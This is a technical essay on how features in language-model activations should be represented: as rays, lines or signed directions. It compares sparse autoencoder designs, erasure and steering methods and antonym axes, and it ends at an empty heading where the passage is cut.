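All four methods raised the HarmBench score by about 50 points. AbsTopK lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9 points, whereas the other SAEs lowered it by more than 3. The difference-in-means vector did about as well as AbsTopK, but it needs labelled examples. The experiment covered two layers in each of two models. AbsTopK had or tied for the best MMLU score in all four cases, while the difference-in-means vector had a better HarmBench score in three. These two methods never differed by more than a point on either test, which is too little to rank them without margins of error.

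A difference-in-means vector is by construction a displacement between two groups, and AbsTopK may have done well because it found a displacement too. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they cover only steering that made the model safer. If the feature is a signed direction, steering the opposite way should also make the model less cautious than it was before steering.

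AbsTopK also beat both other SAEs in 40 of 48 comparisons on six further tasks. It won every comparison on one task that bears more directly on two-sided features. The experimenters first trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could use gender to identify the profession. They then deleted selected latents and measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK achieved a share of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. We would expect such a lead if gender is a single axis, because deleting one two-sided latent removes both ends.

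### Better features or more capacity

The lower reconstruction error has a simpler explanation. For any signed coefficient a and decoder vector d,

a·d = ReLU(a)·d + ReLU(−a)·(−d)

A coefficient of −4 on d is the same as a coefficient of 4 on −d. A dictionary of P vectors with signed coefficients is therefore equivalent to a dictionary of 2P vectors, in opposite pairs, with nonnegative coefficients. Both need the same number of active latents, because at most one vector in each pair is active at a time.

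The equivalence extends to the encoder. Suppose a TopK SAE has 2P latents whose encoder weights and biases also come in opposite pairs. For the vector u in the table, it would compute the four original values and their negatives (−3, 4, −0.8 and 0.5). The two largest of the eight values are 4 and 3, which correspond to the −4 and 3 that AbsTopK keeps.

So the comparison at equal width was uneven. The SAEs for Gemma2-2B had 16 latents for each of roughly 2,300 dimensions, or about 37,000 latents per SAE. The AbsTopK SAE was in effect a nonnegative dictionary of 74,000 vectors, and it was compared with nonnegative dictionaries half that size.

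If both dictionaries had ideal codes, the signed one would reconstruct activations at least as well as a nonnegative dictionary of the same size, because it could use the same positive coefficients. Negative coefficients might reduce its error further even if every feature in the model were a ray, since one signed latent could represent two unrelated rays that point in roughly opposite directions. The encoders of real SAEs are imperfect, so the signed dictionary won't necessarily have lower error, but lower error at equal width is still only weak evidence for two-sided features. The same objection applies to the gender test if the experimenters deleted equally many latents from each SAE, because each AbsTopK latent covers two half-lines.

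Defenders of signed dictionaries can reply that the extra capacity takes little storage, because an AbsTopK SAE stores half as many vectors as its nonnegative equivalent. Its codes also need no more bits, because the signed SAE uses one bit per active latent to record the sign, while the nonnegative SAE uses one extra bit to choose from twice as many latents. But the saving is worthwhile only if opposite pairs suit the data. A nonnegative SAE with 2P latents can use opposite pairs or any other arrangement, so with ideal training it would reconstruct activations at least as well as a signed SAE with P latents.

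A fairer test would compare a signed dictionary with a nonnegative one of twice the width. The nonnegative dictionary should do clearly better if most features are rays, because each of its 2P vectors can represent a different feature. If most features have two poles, it should learn mostly opposite pairs and do little better than the signed one. The October 2025 version of *AbsTopK* used the same expansion factor for every SAE, so its results can't distinguish these cases, but Wieciech and colleagues have since tested a signed dictionary at half width.

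## The case for a line, in which sign and scale are conventions

A researcher who finds the vector for grammatical number in a language model can store it pointing towards the plural or the singular, and at length 1 or 5. Neither choice changes the network. On the line view, the feature is the one-dimensional subspace that all these versions span.

The additive formula contains only the product of coefficient and vector, so multiplying the vector by a nonzero number and dividing the coefficient by the same number leaves the activation unchanged. On the line view, the sign and scale of the vector and coefficient are conventions.

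### Operations that already use lines

The clearest example is erasure, which removes a concept from an activation h with the projection h − (u·h)u so that later layers can't use it. Replacing u with −u makes no difference, because the two minus signs cancel.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) is the axis for grammatical number, with plural on the positive side, and the perpendicular vector p = (−0.8, 0.6) stands for everything else about the context. After "The kids", where the next verb should be plural, the activation is 5u + 5p = (−1, 7). After "The kid", it is −5u + 5p = (−7, −1).

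| Context | Vector used | Dot product with h | Part removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kids", h = (−1, 7) | u | 5 | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| "The kids", h = (−1, 7) | −u | −5 | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| "The kid", h = (−7, −1) | u | −5 | (−3, −4) | (−4, 3) |
| "The kid", h = (−7, −1) | −u | 5 | (−3, −4) | (−4, 3) |

Both contexts end at the same point, so later layers can't distinguish them. The vector's length doesn't matter either, as long as the formula divides by the squared length. With v = (3, 4) and the plural context, v·h and v·v are both 25, so the projection again removes (3, 4).

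Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, tested this kind of erasure on English verbs such as "walk" and "walks" in GPT-2 large and Llama 2. They found a line for number with an existing method, LEACE, then compared how much the activations revealed about the next verb's number before and after the projection. A naive comparison can mislead because the choice of verb may reveal the number even after a perfect erasure, as it would if a model used "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Guerner and colleagues therefore treated the part of an activation on the line as independent of the remainder, and combined parts from different contexts.

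By this measure, erasing one line removed 78% of the information about grammatical number in GPT-2 large and 76% in Llama 2, with almost no loss of other information about the next word. The line alone carried only 52% and 55% of the information about number, so it does not fully account for number in either model. Erasing a line for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2 removed less, 57%. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model's smaller size and more limited training data.

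Principal component analysis also produces lines. It finds the axis along which activations vary most, and the sign of u is arbitrary because u·h and −u·h have the same variance. Researchers can compare two principal components using the absolute value of their cosine, which is 1 for u and −u, whereas the ordinary cosine is −1.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention by defining two vectors as parallel if one is any nonzero multiple of the other. A word pair with the difference −u therefore counts as parallel to pairs with the differences 2u and 5u, which the definition of Park and colleagues rules out.

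### When two descriptions count as the same

Yao and colleagues give the most general argument for treating sign and scale as conventions. Networks that compute the same function can have different activations, so anyone making a claim about a representation has to specify which differences are only changes in description.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the problem on two small image classifiers by multiplying the activations of a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the weights of the final classifier by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. The list of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed too. The number of images on both the old and new lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.72 in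 both networks. A finding about these angles or neighbours would depend on the choice of coordinates, which the network's predictions do not determine.

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify a group, an object space, a procedure and a predicate. The group is the set of changes to the activations that count as redescription. The object space determines what kind of object the feature is, such as a vector or a line, and how a redescription acts on it. The procedure extracts the object from the activations, and the predicate is the statement the researcher makes about the object.

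Suppose someone claims that grammatical number has the same line in nouns and verbs. The group could contain every map h → Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. The objects are lines. The procedure computes one difference-in-means vector for nouns and another for verbs, and keeps only the line each one spans. The predicate is that the two lines coincide.

Such a claim must meet two conditions. Redescribing the activations and then extracting the lines must give the same result as extracting the lines and then redescribing them, and the redescription must not change whether the predicate is true. This claim meets both because the shift cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so each difference v becomes Av, and two vectors on one line remain on one line.

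The claim that two lines are perpendicular would not meet the second condition. Doubling the first entry of every vector turns u and p into (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.6, 0.6), which changes their cosine from 0 to about −0.58.

The framework uses three main groups, each contained in the next. Yao and colleagues assign each quantity to the largest of these groups that preserves it, and the last column gives some examples.

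| Group | Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometry | rotations, reflections and shifts | lengths, distances and everything below | size of an activation or a steering vector, SAE reconstruction error |
| Similarity | the same, plus one positive rescaling of the whole space | angles, ratios of distances and everything below | cosine, leading principal components |
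| Affine | any invertible linear map, plus shifts | lines, the dimensions of subspaces and of their intersections | exact rank, span |

A claim that holds for the affine group is more informative about the model than one that holds only for isometries, because it doesn't depend on a choice of length or angle. Almost any claim holds for a small enough group, so Yao and colleagues judge a claim's strength by the largest group for which it holds. Later steps in an analysis can shrink that group. If a researcher finds a vector by difference in means, compares it with others by cosine and then calibrates it by length, the conclusion is guaranteed only for isometries, because the last step depends on length.

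In this framework, a one-dimensional feature "naturally lives in" projective space, where each point is a line. Lines remain lines under every change in the table. Planes also remain planes, so the circular features that Engels and colleagues found fit the framework too, with a plane in place of the line.

### Why redescription does not remove the sign

An invertible linear map also sends half-lines to half-lines, so the fact that lines survive such a map is no reason to prefer a line to a ray. Even a map that reverses every vector in the space leaves the coefficient unchanged. The feature vector u becomes −u, and the contribution 5u becomes −5u, which is 5 times the new feature vector. Yao and colleagues note that the coefficients in the additive formula stay the same after an affine change, provided that the offset b changes along with the feature vectors. The statement that plural contexts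 lie on the positive side of a particular vector is therefore as robust as any statement about lines.

Marconato and colleagues strengthen this objection by proving that if two pairs of words have parallel differences, the log-odds within one pair are the same multiple β of the log-odds within the other for every text. If the difference is 5u for "man" and "woman" and 2u for "king" and "queen", β is 2.5. A third pair with the difference −u has a β of −0.5 relative to "king" and "queen", so any text that makes "queen" more likely than "king" also makes the first word of the third pair more likely than the second. The model's predictions determine the sign of β, so every model with the same predictions must share it.

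The same work shows that, at the last layer, two language models with equal predictions and equal dimensions differ by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors in one of them span the whole space. If they don't, the parts that don't affect the predictions can differ in any way. Some linear properties hold either in every model with those predictions or in none. These results explain why a line might reappear in a second model, but the second model would also preserve the order of the line's two ends.

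The better argument for lines is that changing the signs of both a feature vector and its coefficient leaves the activations unchanged. Yao and colleagues treat such trades between coefficient and vector as a separate ambiguity. But the trades include a change of sign only if coefficients may be negative, which defenders of rays deny. They could accept the whole framework and still represent features as half-lines.

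Even erasure needs more than a line, because the projection formula uses a dot product, which defines right angles. Suppose we double the first entry of every vector in the grammatical example and then project in the new coordinates. Both contexts again end at a single point, about (−3.85, 5.77), so the distinction between singular and plural still disappears. But the original projection ended at (−4, 3), which becomes (−8, 3) in the new coordinates. The line is enough to determine which distinction the projection removes, but where the activation ends up also depends on the choice of right angles.

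Researchers can make that choice openly. Cain describes one way to make it, called whitening, which changes the coordinates so that the activations have equal spread in every direction. Park and colleagues chose an inner product that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. This choice is open to dispute. Yao and colleagues cite Golechha and others, who argue that nearly perpendicular vectors are common in high dimensions anyway and that whitening can produce them. Yao and colleagues also address the objection that their own framework only relabels old assumptions. They reply that it turns such disputes into a precise question about which inner product to use.

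### Where sign and scale are free inside a transformer

We can redescribe vectors most freely inside attention, which lets a model use information from earlier words. Attention computes a query vector for the current word and a key vector for each word it might draw on. The dot product of query and key, called the score, determines how much weight the earlier word gets. For the query (1, 1) and the key (3, 4), the score is 7. Reversing the signs of both vectors leaves it at 7. So does halving the first entry of the query and doubling the first entry of the key, which gives (0.5, 1) and (6, 4).

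One could make either change to all of a network's queries and keys without affecting its output. Yao and colleagues conclude that lengths and angles among keys aren't properties of the function the model computes. They apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Under this rule, two networks with identical outputs could discard the keys for different words. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they do dispute that the cosines explain why. Rotary position encoding, a common way to encode each word's position, restricts which changes are possible, but the cosines can still vary.

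These changes do nothing to the activations that pass from layer to layer, which are the ones that researchers usually probe and steer. For those, the relevant part of the architecture is normalisation. Many language models apply RMSNorm to an activation before a component reads it. Leaving aside some learned weights and a small stabilising constant, RMSNorm divides the activation by its root mean square:

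RMSNorm(h) = h / √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n)

Multiplying h by a positive number c multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, so the result stays the same. If c is negative, the numerator changes sign but the denominator stays positive, so the result changes sign.

| Activation | As a sum | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5u | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (6, 8) | 10u | (0.85, 1.13) |
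| (−3, −4) | −5u | (−0.85, −1.13) |
| (4, 4) | 5u + (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (7, 8) | 10u + (1, 0) | (0.93, 1.06) |
| (−2, −4) | −5u + (1, 0) | (−0.63, −1.26) |

The first three rows show that a component after RMSNorm receives the same input from every point on a half-line, but opposite inputs from the two halves of a line. The whole activation therefore behaves like a ray at this point in the network.

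The last three rows concern one feature among several. Doubling the coefficient of u from 5 to 10 while the other feature stays the same changes their proportions, and so changes the normalised result. RMSNorm therefore doesn't make the scale of one feature a convention, although it limits the effect of very large coefficients.

The scale of the whole activation also affects later computation. In the usual design, a component reads a normalised copy of the activation but adds its output to the original. Suppose a component responds to (1, 1) with the output (1, −1). The activation (4, 4) then becomes (5, 3). The activation (8, 8) has the same normalised copy and receives the same output, so it becomes (9, 7). Because (9, 7) is not a multiple of (5, 3), the next component gets a different input. Only the final normalisation discards the overall scale completely, because the model adds nothing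 after it.

Reversing an activation in a fixed network usually changes the output. The sign can still be a convention, because redescribing a network also adjusts its weights. If we reverse every activation and adjust all the weights that write or read it, the output stays the same. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) treats activations as equivalent under rotations and reflections combined with a positive rescaling. One of these reflections reverses only the axis u, so a second network could behave the same way with the plural at −u. Rescaling individual entries separately can also preserve the function if the inverse rescaling can be built into the next operation.

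The sign of a vector is arbitrary when we compare networks, but within one network the fixed weights determine which side corresponds to plural. Someone who works with a single trained model may reasonably care only about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask anyone who draws wider conclusions from the model's geometry to show that it is stable across training runs.

### Adding orientation and scale back

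The vectors 5u, 10u and −5u all span the same line, so a line alone can't specify "more plural" or "towards the plural". A researcher can erase grammatical number without knowing the sign or scale, but needs both to change it.

To make the next verb plural, Guerner and colleagues removed the part of the activation on the line and replaced it with the corresponding part from a context that called for a plural verb. In the earlier example, erasure leaves (−4, 3). Adding 5u then gives the plural activation, and adding −5u gives the singular one. Labelled contexts are needed to determine which sign gives the plural and how far to move, because the line alone fixes neither. With this information, both English models gave the requested form the higher probability almost as often as they had originally given it to the correct form, but the procedure failed for French gender.

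Defenders of the line view can reply that orientation and scale are extra structure that researchers should declare, not assume. For grammatical number, researchers could declare that positive values mean plural and that one unit is half the distance between the average singular and average plural activations. The coefficients of the two contexts would then be 1 and −1. The line, orientation and unit make up an ordinary feature vector, but each part has a stated justification.

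The audits by Yao and colleagues suggest that such declarations are often missing. Their leading example is the study that used one vector both as a displacement with a length and as a scale-free line. Steering methods also differ in how they set a vector's length. Contrastive Activation Addition gives its vectors equal length across behaviours but not across layers, even though activations tend to grow from layer to layer. Activation Addition keeps whatever length the example activations produce. The same numerical strength can therefore produce different displacements in the two methods.

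Inference-Time Intervention comes closer to a declared scale. It normalises a direction and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so if all activations doubled, the added vector would double too. Some of its directions come from probes, whose weights belong to a different space from steering vectors, so using them to steer still requires choosing how to measure angles.

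Choosing a unit settles scale, because any positive unit works as long as everyone uses the same one. Choosing an orientation settles which end of the line counts as positive, but not whether the negative half belongs to the same feature, which depends on the network. If features for the Golden Gate Bridge and Python error messages occupy opposite halves of one line, erasing the line removes both, and a researcher who has recorded only the line would not know that it held two features.

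## What the negative side of a direction means

A coefficient of −2 for praise in a film review might mean that the review is hostile, or only that it contains no praise. The network might also use the negative half of the line for something unrelated, such as whether the text is in French.

Each reading suits a different geometric object and predicts different observations:

| Meaning of −2 | Object it favours | What texts with negative values share | Effect of pushing the coefficient to −4 |
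|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite concept | signed direction | hostility | more hostile text |
| Absence | ray | nothing except a lack of praise | no further change in praise |
| An unrelated feature | two rays on one line | French | more French |

A line alone gives no reason to prefer any of these readings, because it has no negative side until someone chooses which direction is positive. The sign of a coefficient also depends on where zero is set, which is a separate choice.

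### Where zero lies

If three activations have coefficients 2, 4 and 6, the coefficients are all positive, but measured from their mean of 4 they become −2, 0 and 2. The activations themselves don't change, because in the formula h = b + a·v, subtracting 4 from every coefficient a and adding 4v to the offset b leaves every h the same.

The mean also depends on the dataset. If we add a fourth activation with a coefficient of 12, the mean rises to 6, and the activation whose centered coefficient was zero now has one of −2. The median of the four is 5. An activation with a coefficient of 6 has a value of 6 measured from the original zero, 0 from the mean and 1 from the median.

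A difference-in-means vector doesn't supply a zero either, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the difference unchanged. A researcher could put zero halfway between the two means, but this can produce negative values even for a ray. If texts about the Golden Gate Bridge average 6 and all others are at 0, the midpoint is 3. Measured from there, an essay on tax law scores −3, which means the feature is absent.

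In an SAE, the decoder bias acts as the zero and is learned during training. Dorrell found that the best bias in one dimension is the median of the data. In more dimensions, with near-perfect reconstruction, it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. At most half the data can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent in an opposite pair should be active on more than half of inputs. The dense latents in SAEs for Gemma 2, which are active unusually often, stay within this limit.

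Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured how often dense latents have an opposite. They scored each latent by the largest product of two cosines it had with any other latent, one between the encoder vectors and one between the decoder vectors. A pair with both cosines at −0.95 would score about 0.90. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

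They also checked whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training. They removed the subspace that these latents span from the layer 25 activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense subspace seems to be a property of the language model itself.

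Some of these latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. This distance is never negative, but an SAE whose zero lies at a typical distance needs one latent for late tokens and another for early ones. A negative value then means "earlier than usual", so the negative side still carries information about position and does not represent an opposite concept.

### A latent with two sides and a dead zone

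Wieciech and colleagues designed an SAE whose latents can be positive, negative or absent. It extends the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. For a latent with the unit decoder vector d, the encoder first computes

t = d·(h − b_dec)

It then rescales and shifts t to produce a gate value. The latent is positive if the gate value is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower threshold, and exactly zero in the dead zone between them. Training sets both thresholds.

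Suppose d = u = (0.6, 0.8), the bias b_dec is zero, the gate value is t, and the dead zone runs from −1 to 1. The latent's value is 5 for h1 = (3, 4) and −2 for h2 = (−1.2, −1.6). For (1, 0), which contains only a different feature, t is 0.6 and the latent is zero. The ReLU latent in the earlier example gave 4, 0 and 0 for these three vectors, so it couldn't distinguish h2 from (1, 0). It also reduced the first value from 5 to 4. Here the thresholds decide only whether the latent is active and are not subtracted from its value.

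The sign of t still depends on the bias. If b_dec were 4u, t would be 1 for h1, which is not above the threshold, so the latent would be zero. For (1, 0), t would be −3.4, which is strongly negative even though that activation contains none of the feature.

In the trained SAEs, the median dead zone was 7 to 12 times as wide as the standard deviation of the gate value. About 64 of 16,384 latents were active at a time, so the average latent was off for more than 99% of tokens. A negative value in these SAEs is therefore rare and quite different from the feature being absent, which is the usual state.

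The argument for a signed SAE is that it can use fewer latents. If a fraction p of features come in exactly opposite pairs, it needs only 1 − p/2 times as many. With 1,000 features and p = 0.4, that is 800 latents. Each signed latent has three extra parameters, but with 2,048-dimensional activations, the signed SAE still has fewer parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3%.

Wieciech and colleagues first tried the SAE on artificial data with 128 features, all two-sided. With 128 latents, its error was within 0.1% of the error of a nonnegative Gated SAE with 256 latents. A Gated SAE with 128 latents had about 30% more error. So half as many latents are enough when every feature is two-sided.

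### Half as many latents in real models

Wieciech and colleagues ran their main experiments on two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They trained SAEs at three sites halfway through each model: the attention output, the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately) and the residual stream (the running activation to which both add their results). They trained every SAE three times with different random seeds, and compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to nonnegative Gated SAEs with 32,768.

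The table shows the signed SAE's result minus the nonnegative SAE's, with about 64 active latents per token. R² is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and a dead latent is one that never becomes active. The last column covers only the signed SAE.

| Model and site | Difference in R² | Difference in share of dead latents | Share of latents with usable values on both sides |
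|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | 0.283 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | 0.481 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | 0.767 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | 0.322 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | 0.082 |

R² never differed by more than 0.025 at other sparsity levels either. The nonnegative SAE did not perform clearly better, though we would expect it to if most features were rays. This looks like good evidence for two-sided features.

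The dead latents undermine this argument. At Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the nonnegative SAE's latents were dead, which left roughly 8,600 working ones, while the signed SAE had more than 16,300. By the same calculation, the signed SAE had more working latents at four of the other five sites and about the same number at SmolLM3's residual stream. The nonnegative SAE had twice as many latents in total but not twice as many working ones, so the comparison doesn't show what a nonnegative dictionary could do with twice as many working vectors.

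At full width, the signed design failed to train properly on SmolLM3's residual stream, with R² as low as −4.3. The failure began when training started to adjust the thresholds. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented it, and the half-width SAE at that site used this fix.

The table's last column gives the share of latents that were active with each sign on at least 32 held-out tokens, strongly enough to estimate the scale of each side. Including the full-width signed SAEs, the share ranged from 0.039 to 0.767. Wieciech and colleagues call it a measure of capacity rather than meaning, so it is not the proportion of features with two poles. Two unrelated features packed into one latent raise the share, while a real two-sided feature lowers it if one side is rare or if the SAE has failed to merge the two halves.

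At Pythia's MLP output, all of the AbsTopK SAE's latents had usable values on both the positive and negative sides, compared with 28% of the half-width signed SAE's latents. Both SAEs reconstructed the same activations, so the difference must come from the SAEs.

### A blinded audit of the two sides

To find out what the sides mean, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 25 two-sided latents from each model and site, 150 in all. For each side, they collected 12 passages in which the latent was active and marked the token that activated it. They removed the activation strengths and randomised which side came first. Two language models then independently described each side and classified the relation between the two sides as opposition, same subject without opposition, unrelated, or unclear.

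The judges agreed on a classification for 135 latents and found a coherent opposition in only two of them, or 1.5%. One of the two, in Pythia's residual stream, was positive or negative depending on whether a plural noun was concrete or abstract. Oppositions as clear as AbsTopK's "man" and "woman" latent therefore seem unusual.

The judges found the two sides unrelated for 64% of the signed latents, 59% of AbsTopK latents and 63% of near-opposite pairs in the Gated SAE. When Wieciech and colleagues paired sides from different latents at random, the figure was 65%. By this measure, the two sides of a signed latent were no more related than a random pair.

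The audit probably missed some relations. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the latents, and an opposition is hard to name when one side has no clear meaning. Agreement between the judges was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, the judges recognised them as related 75% of the time.

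The result is also lower than the second-hand figure of 20% for opposite meanings among AbsTopK latents in Gemma2-2B. The language models differed, and the judges may have been asked different questions. For now, the audit's figure deserves more weight because the audit was blind and included random pairs for comparison.

### Why training puts unrelated features together

The training objective favors accurate reconstruction with few active latents, whether or not people can name the opposition between a latent's two sides. Wieciech and colleagues calculated how much is lost when one latent represents two equally important features that never occur together. If the features' unit vectors have a cosine c of zero or less, the best shared vector loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their combined squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 10% for vectors such as (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose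 cosine is −0.8, and 50% for perpendicular vectors.

Training therefore favors features that the language model already represents in roughly opposite directions, whatever those features mean. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks represented unrelated features in roughly opposite directions.

Limiting a latent to one vector can still be worth the loss. One latent in Pythia's attention output was positive in sentences about a campaign group for education reform and negative in text about Rupert Murdoch's media companies. Wieciech and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it is weak evidence about the typical latent, but it shows that a latent can have two recognisable sides that aren't opposites.

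### Editing one latent in both directions

In the second experiment, Wieciech and colleagues tested how the two sides affect the model's output. Using largely the same latents, they took passages in which a latent was active and replaced its value with each of seven others, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They recorded how each edit changed the log-probability of every possible next token.

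They then correlated the changes from the most positive edit with those from the most negative one, and reversed the sign of the result to get a score. Suppose the positive edit changes three tokens by 2, −1 and −1. If the negative edit changes them by −2, 1 and 1, the correlation is −1 and the score is 1. If the negative edit causes the same changes as the positive one, the score is −1.

| What the edit changed | Mean score |
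|---|---|
| One signed latent, Pythia-1B (MLP, attention, residual stream) | 0.97, 0.92, 0.96 |
| One signed latent, SmolLM3-3B (same order) | 0.80, 0.52, 0.80 |
| One AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Two near-opposite latents of a Gated SAE | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| A random vector of the same length | −0.49 to −0.35 |

A single signed latent thus works as a two-way control, but the results for random vectors show that not every vector does. If an edit of size s changes a token's log-probability by ps + qs², reversing the sign of the edit reverses the first term but not the second. With p = 3 and q = 1, edits of 1 and −1 give changes of 4 and −2. With p = 0.1 and q = −1, they give −0.9 and −1.1. Random vectors probably resemble the second case, since pushing either way mostly damaged the model's predictions. High scores suggest that later layers respond roughly linearly to the latent's own vector.

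The negative scores for matched pairs of latents are harder to interpret. Adding c·(−d) to an activation is the same as subtracting c·d, so an exactly opposite pair would have to behave much like one signed latent. The scores therefore suggest that the matched latents were only loosely opposite. This is a reason not to treat such pairs as single axes, but it doesn't show that two nonnegative latents can never control a single axis.

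### How both results can hold

The audit examines the texts that activate each side, while the interventions test which tokens each side makes more or less likely, so their results can disagree. Suppose +u represents the Golden Gate Bridge and −u represents Python error messages. A positive edit makes "bridge" more likely and "traceback" less likely, and a negative edit does the reverse. The latent would score close to 1 on the intervention test, but a judge would rightly call its two sides unrelated.

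Even a ray can get a high score. Suppose a latent has the value 3 in some passage and later layers ignore anything below zero. Raising the value to 5 strengthens the feature, while setting it to −2 removes the feature, as 0 would. The two edits therefore still move the affected tokens in opposite directions. Testing whether later layers ignore negative values would require starting from a passage where the feature is absent and lowering the latent's value below zero. The edits used passages where the latent was already active, so a high score can't distinguish the three readings on its own.

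Together, the two experiments suggest that most two-sided latents in these SAEs represent unrelated features on their two sides, though a few seem to represent opposite concepts. The evidence covers only two small models, each at one depth, and many of the sides remain uninterpreted.

### When the two sides have no fixed meaning

Some near-opposite pairs don't fit any row of the first table. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B whose meaning seemed to depend on the text. In one passage, one latent was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, one was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The active latent often changed when the main topic did.

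To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and generated continuations. A language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a line may work like a register that tracks the current topic. If so, the sign distinguishes two things within a text but has no fixed meaning across texts. They couldn't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise, and they had explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

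A network could also store two features on one axis without giving each its own half. For example, coefficients of −3, −1, 1 and 3 can encode two yes-or-no features if the sign encodes one and the distance from zero encodes the other. The minus sign in −3 would then matter only for the first feature.

A more practical danger is matching a latent to a feature on the negative side of its direction, where the latent can't activate. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which two features had almost exactly opposite vectors. One SAE latent matched both features if the sign of the cosine was ignored, and its absolute cosine with the second was 0.9997. But the latent was active on every sample of the first feature and on none of the second, and removing it had no specific effect on the second. Five such pairs across two SAEs accounted for every feature that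 appeared to be recovered but had no causal effect.

When latents are rays, comparing their vectors as lines produces false matches, because it counts opposite rays as the same. Better training doesn't help, because a more accurate SAE learns the shared axis more precisely, which makes the false match closer.

### Axes built from antonyms

The best evidence for the opposite-concept reading comes from researchers who chose the opposites in advance. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each axis, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the results. They then projected 360 other words onto the axes and compared the projections with survey ratings from about 24 people per word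 on each scale.

The projections and ratings were positively correlated on every axis, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Kozlowski and Boutyline also pushed the representation of a word along one axis in each direction, then asked which end of another scale the model associated with the word. The answers shifted most when the cosine between the two axes was large. For instance, pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft.

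These results show that the axes order words much as people do, but they don't establish where zero lies, because adding 4 to every projection would leave the correlations unchanged. The steering results average pushes in both directions after reversing the sign of the negative ones, so they can't show whether each direction works on its own.

They do not rule out two rays either, because subtracting a ray for ugly from a ray for beautiful would also give a signed axis, as it did for French and Spanish.

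Neutral words could help separate these cases. On a signed direction, the steps from neutral to beautiful and from neutral to ugly should point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. If beautiful and ugly words lie on two perpendicular rays with neutral words at the origin, the steps are perpendicular. Averaging the differences between antonyms can't distinguish these arrangements because it leaves out neutral words. Two rays on one line would also give a cosine near −1, so one would also have to check whether the network ever uses both halves of the line for the same word.

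## Whether the size of a coefficient measures intensity

An activation of 10u lies twice as far along a ray as 5u. According to Olah, both contain the same feature, but 10u contains more of it. In his note for Anthropic, he describes each ray as having a fixed meaning, so the meaning changes only if the angle changes.

The claim that a coefficient's size measures intensity can fail in two ways. The meaning might change along the ray, so that 10u represents something different from 5u. Or the meaning might stay the same while distance along the ray measures something other than intensity.

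### Intensity, confidence and effect

According to Goodfire, researchers hoped that the magnitude of a feature would correspond to "something like intensity or confidence". Intensity and confidence are different quantities. A reviewer who calls a film "pleasant enough" is almost certainly praising it, but only mildly, while "the best film of the year" is strong praise unless the reviewer is being sarcastic. If a network multiplied the strength of the praise, from 0 to 10, by the probability that it is sincere, the coefficient would be 3 both for praise of strength 3 that is certainly sincere and for praise of strength 10 that has a 30% chance of being sincere.

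A third candidate is the size of the feature's effect on later layers. If a later component reads activations with a vector w, the contribution a·v changes its reading by a(w·v). Suppose w·v is 0.1 for one feature and 2 for another. A coefficient of 5 on the first changes the reading by 0.5, while a coefficient of 1 on the second changes it by 2. Even for a single feature, the effect need not be proportional to the coefficient. If doubling a coefficient raises the log-odds of a word from 3 to 6, its probability rises only from 95% to 99.8%.

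Some definitions leave out degree. *Position* (2025), for example, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

### The unit problem

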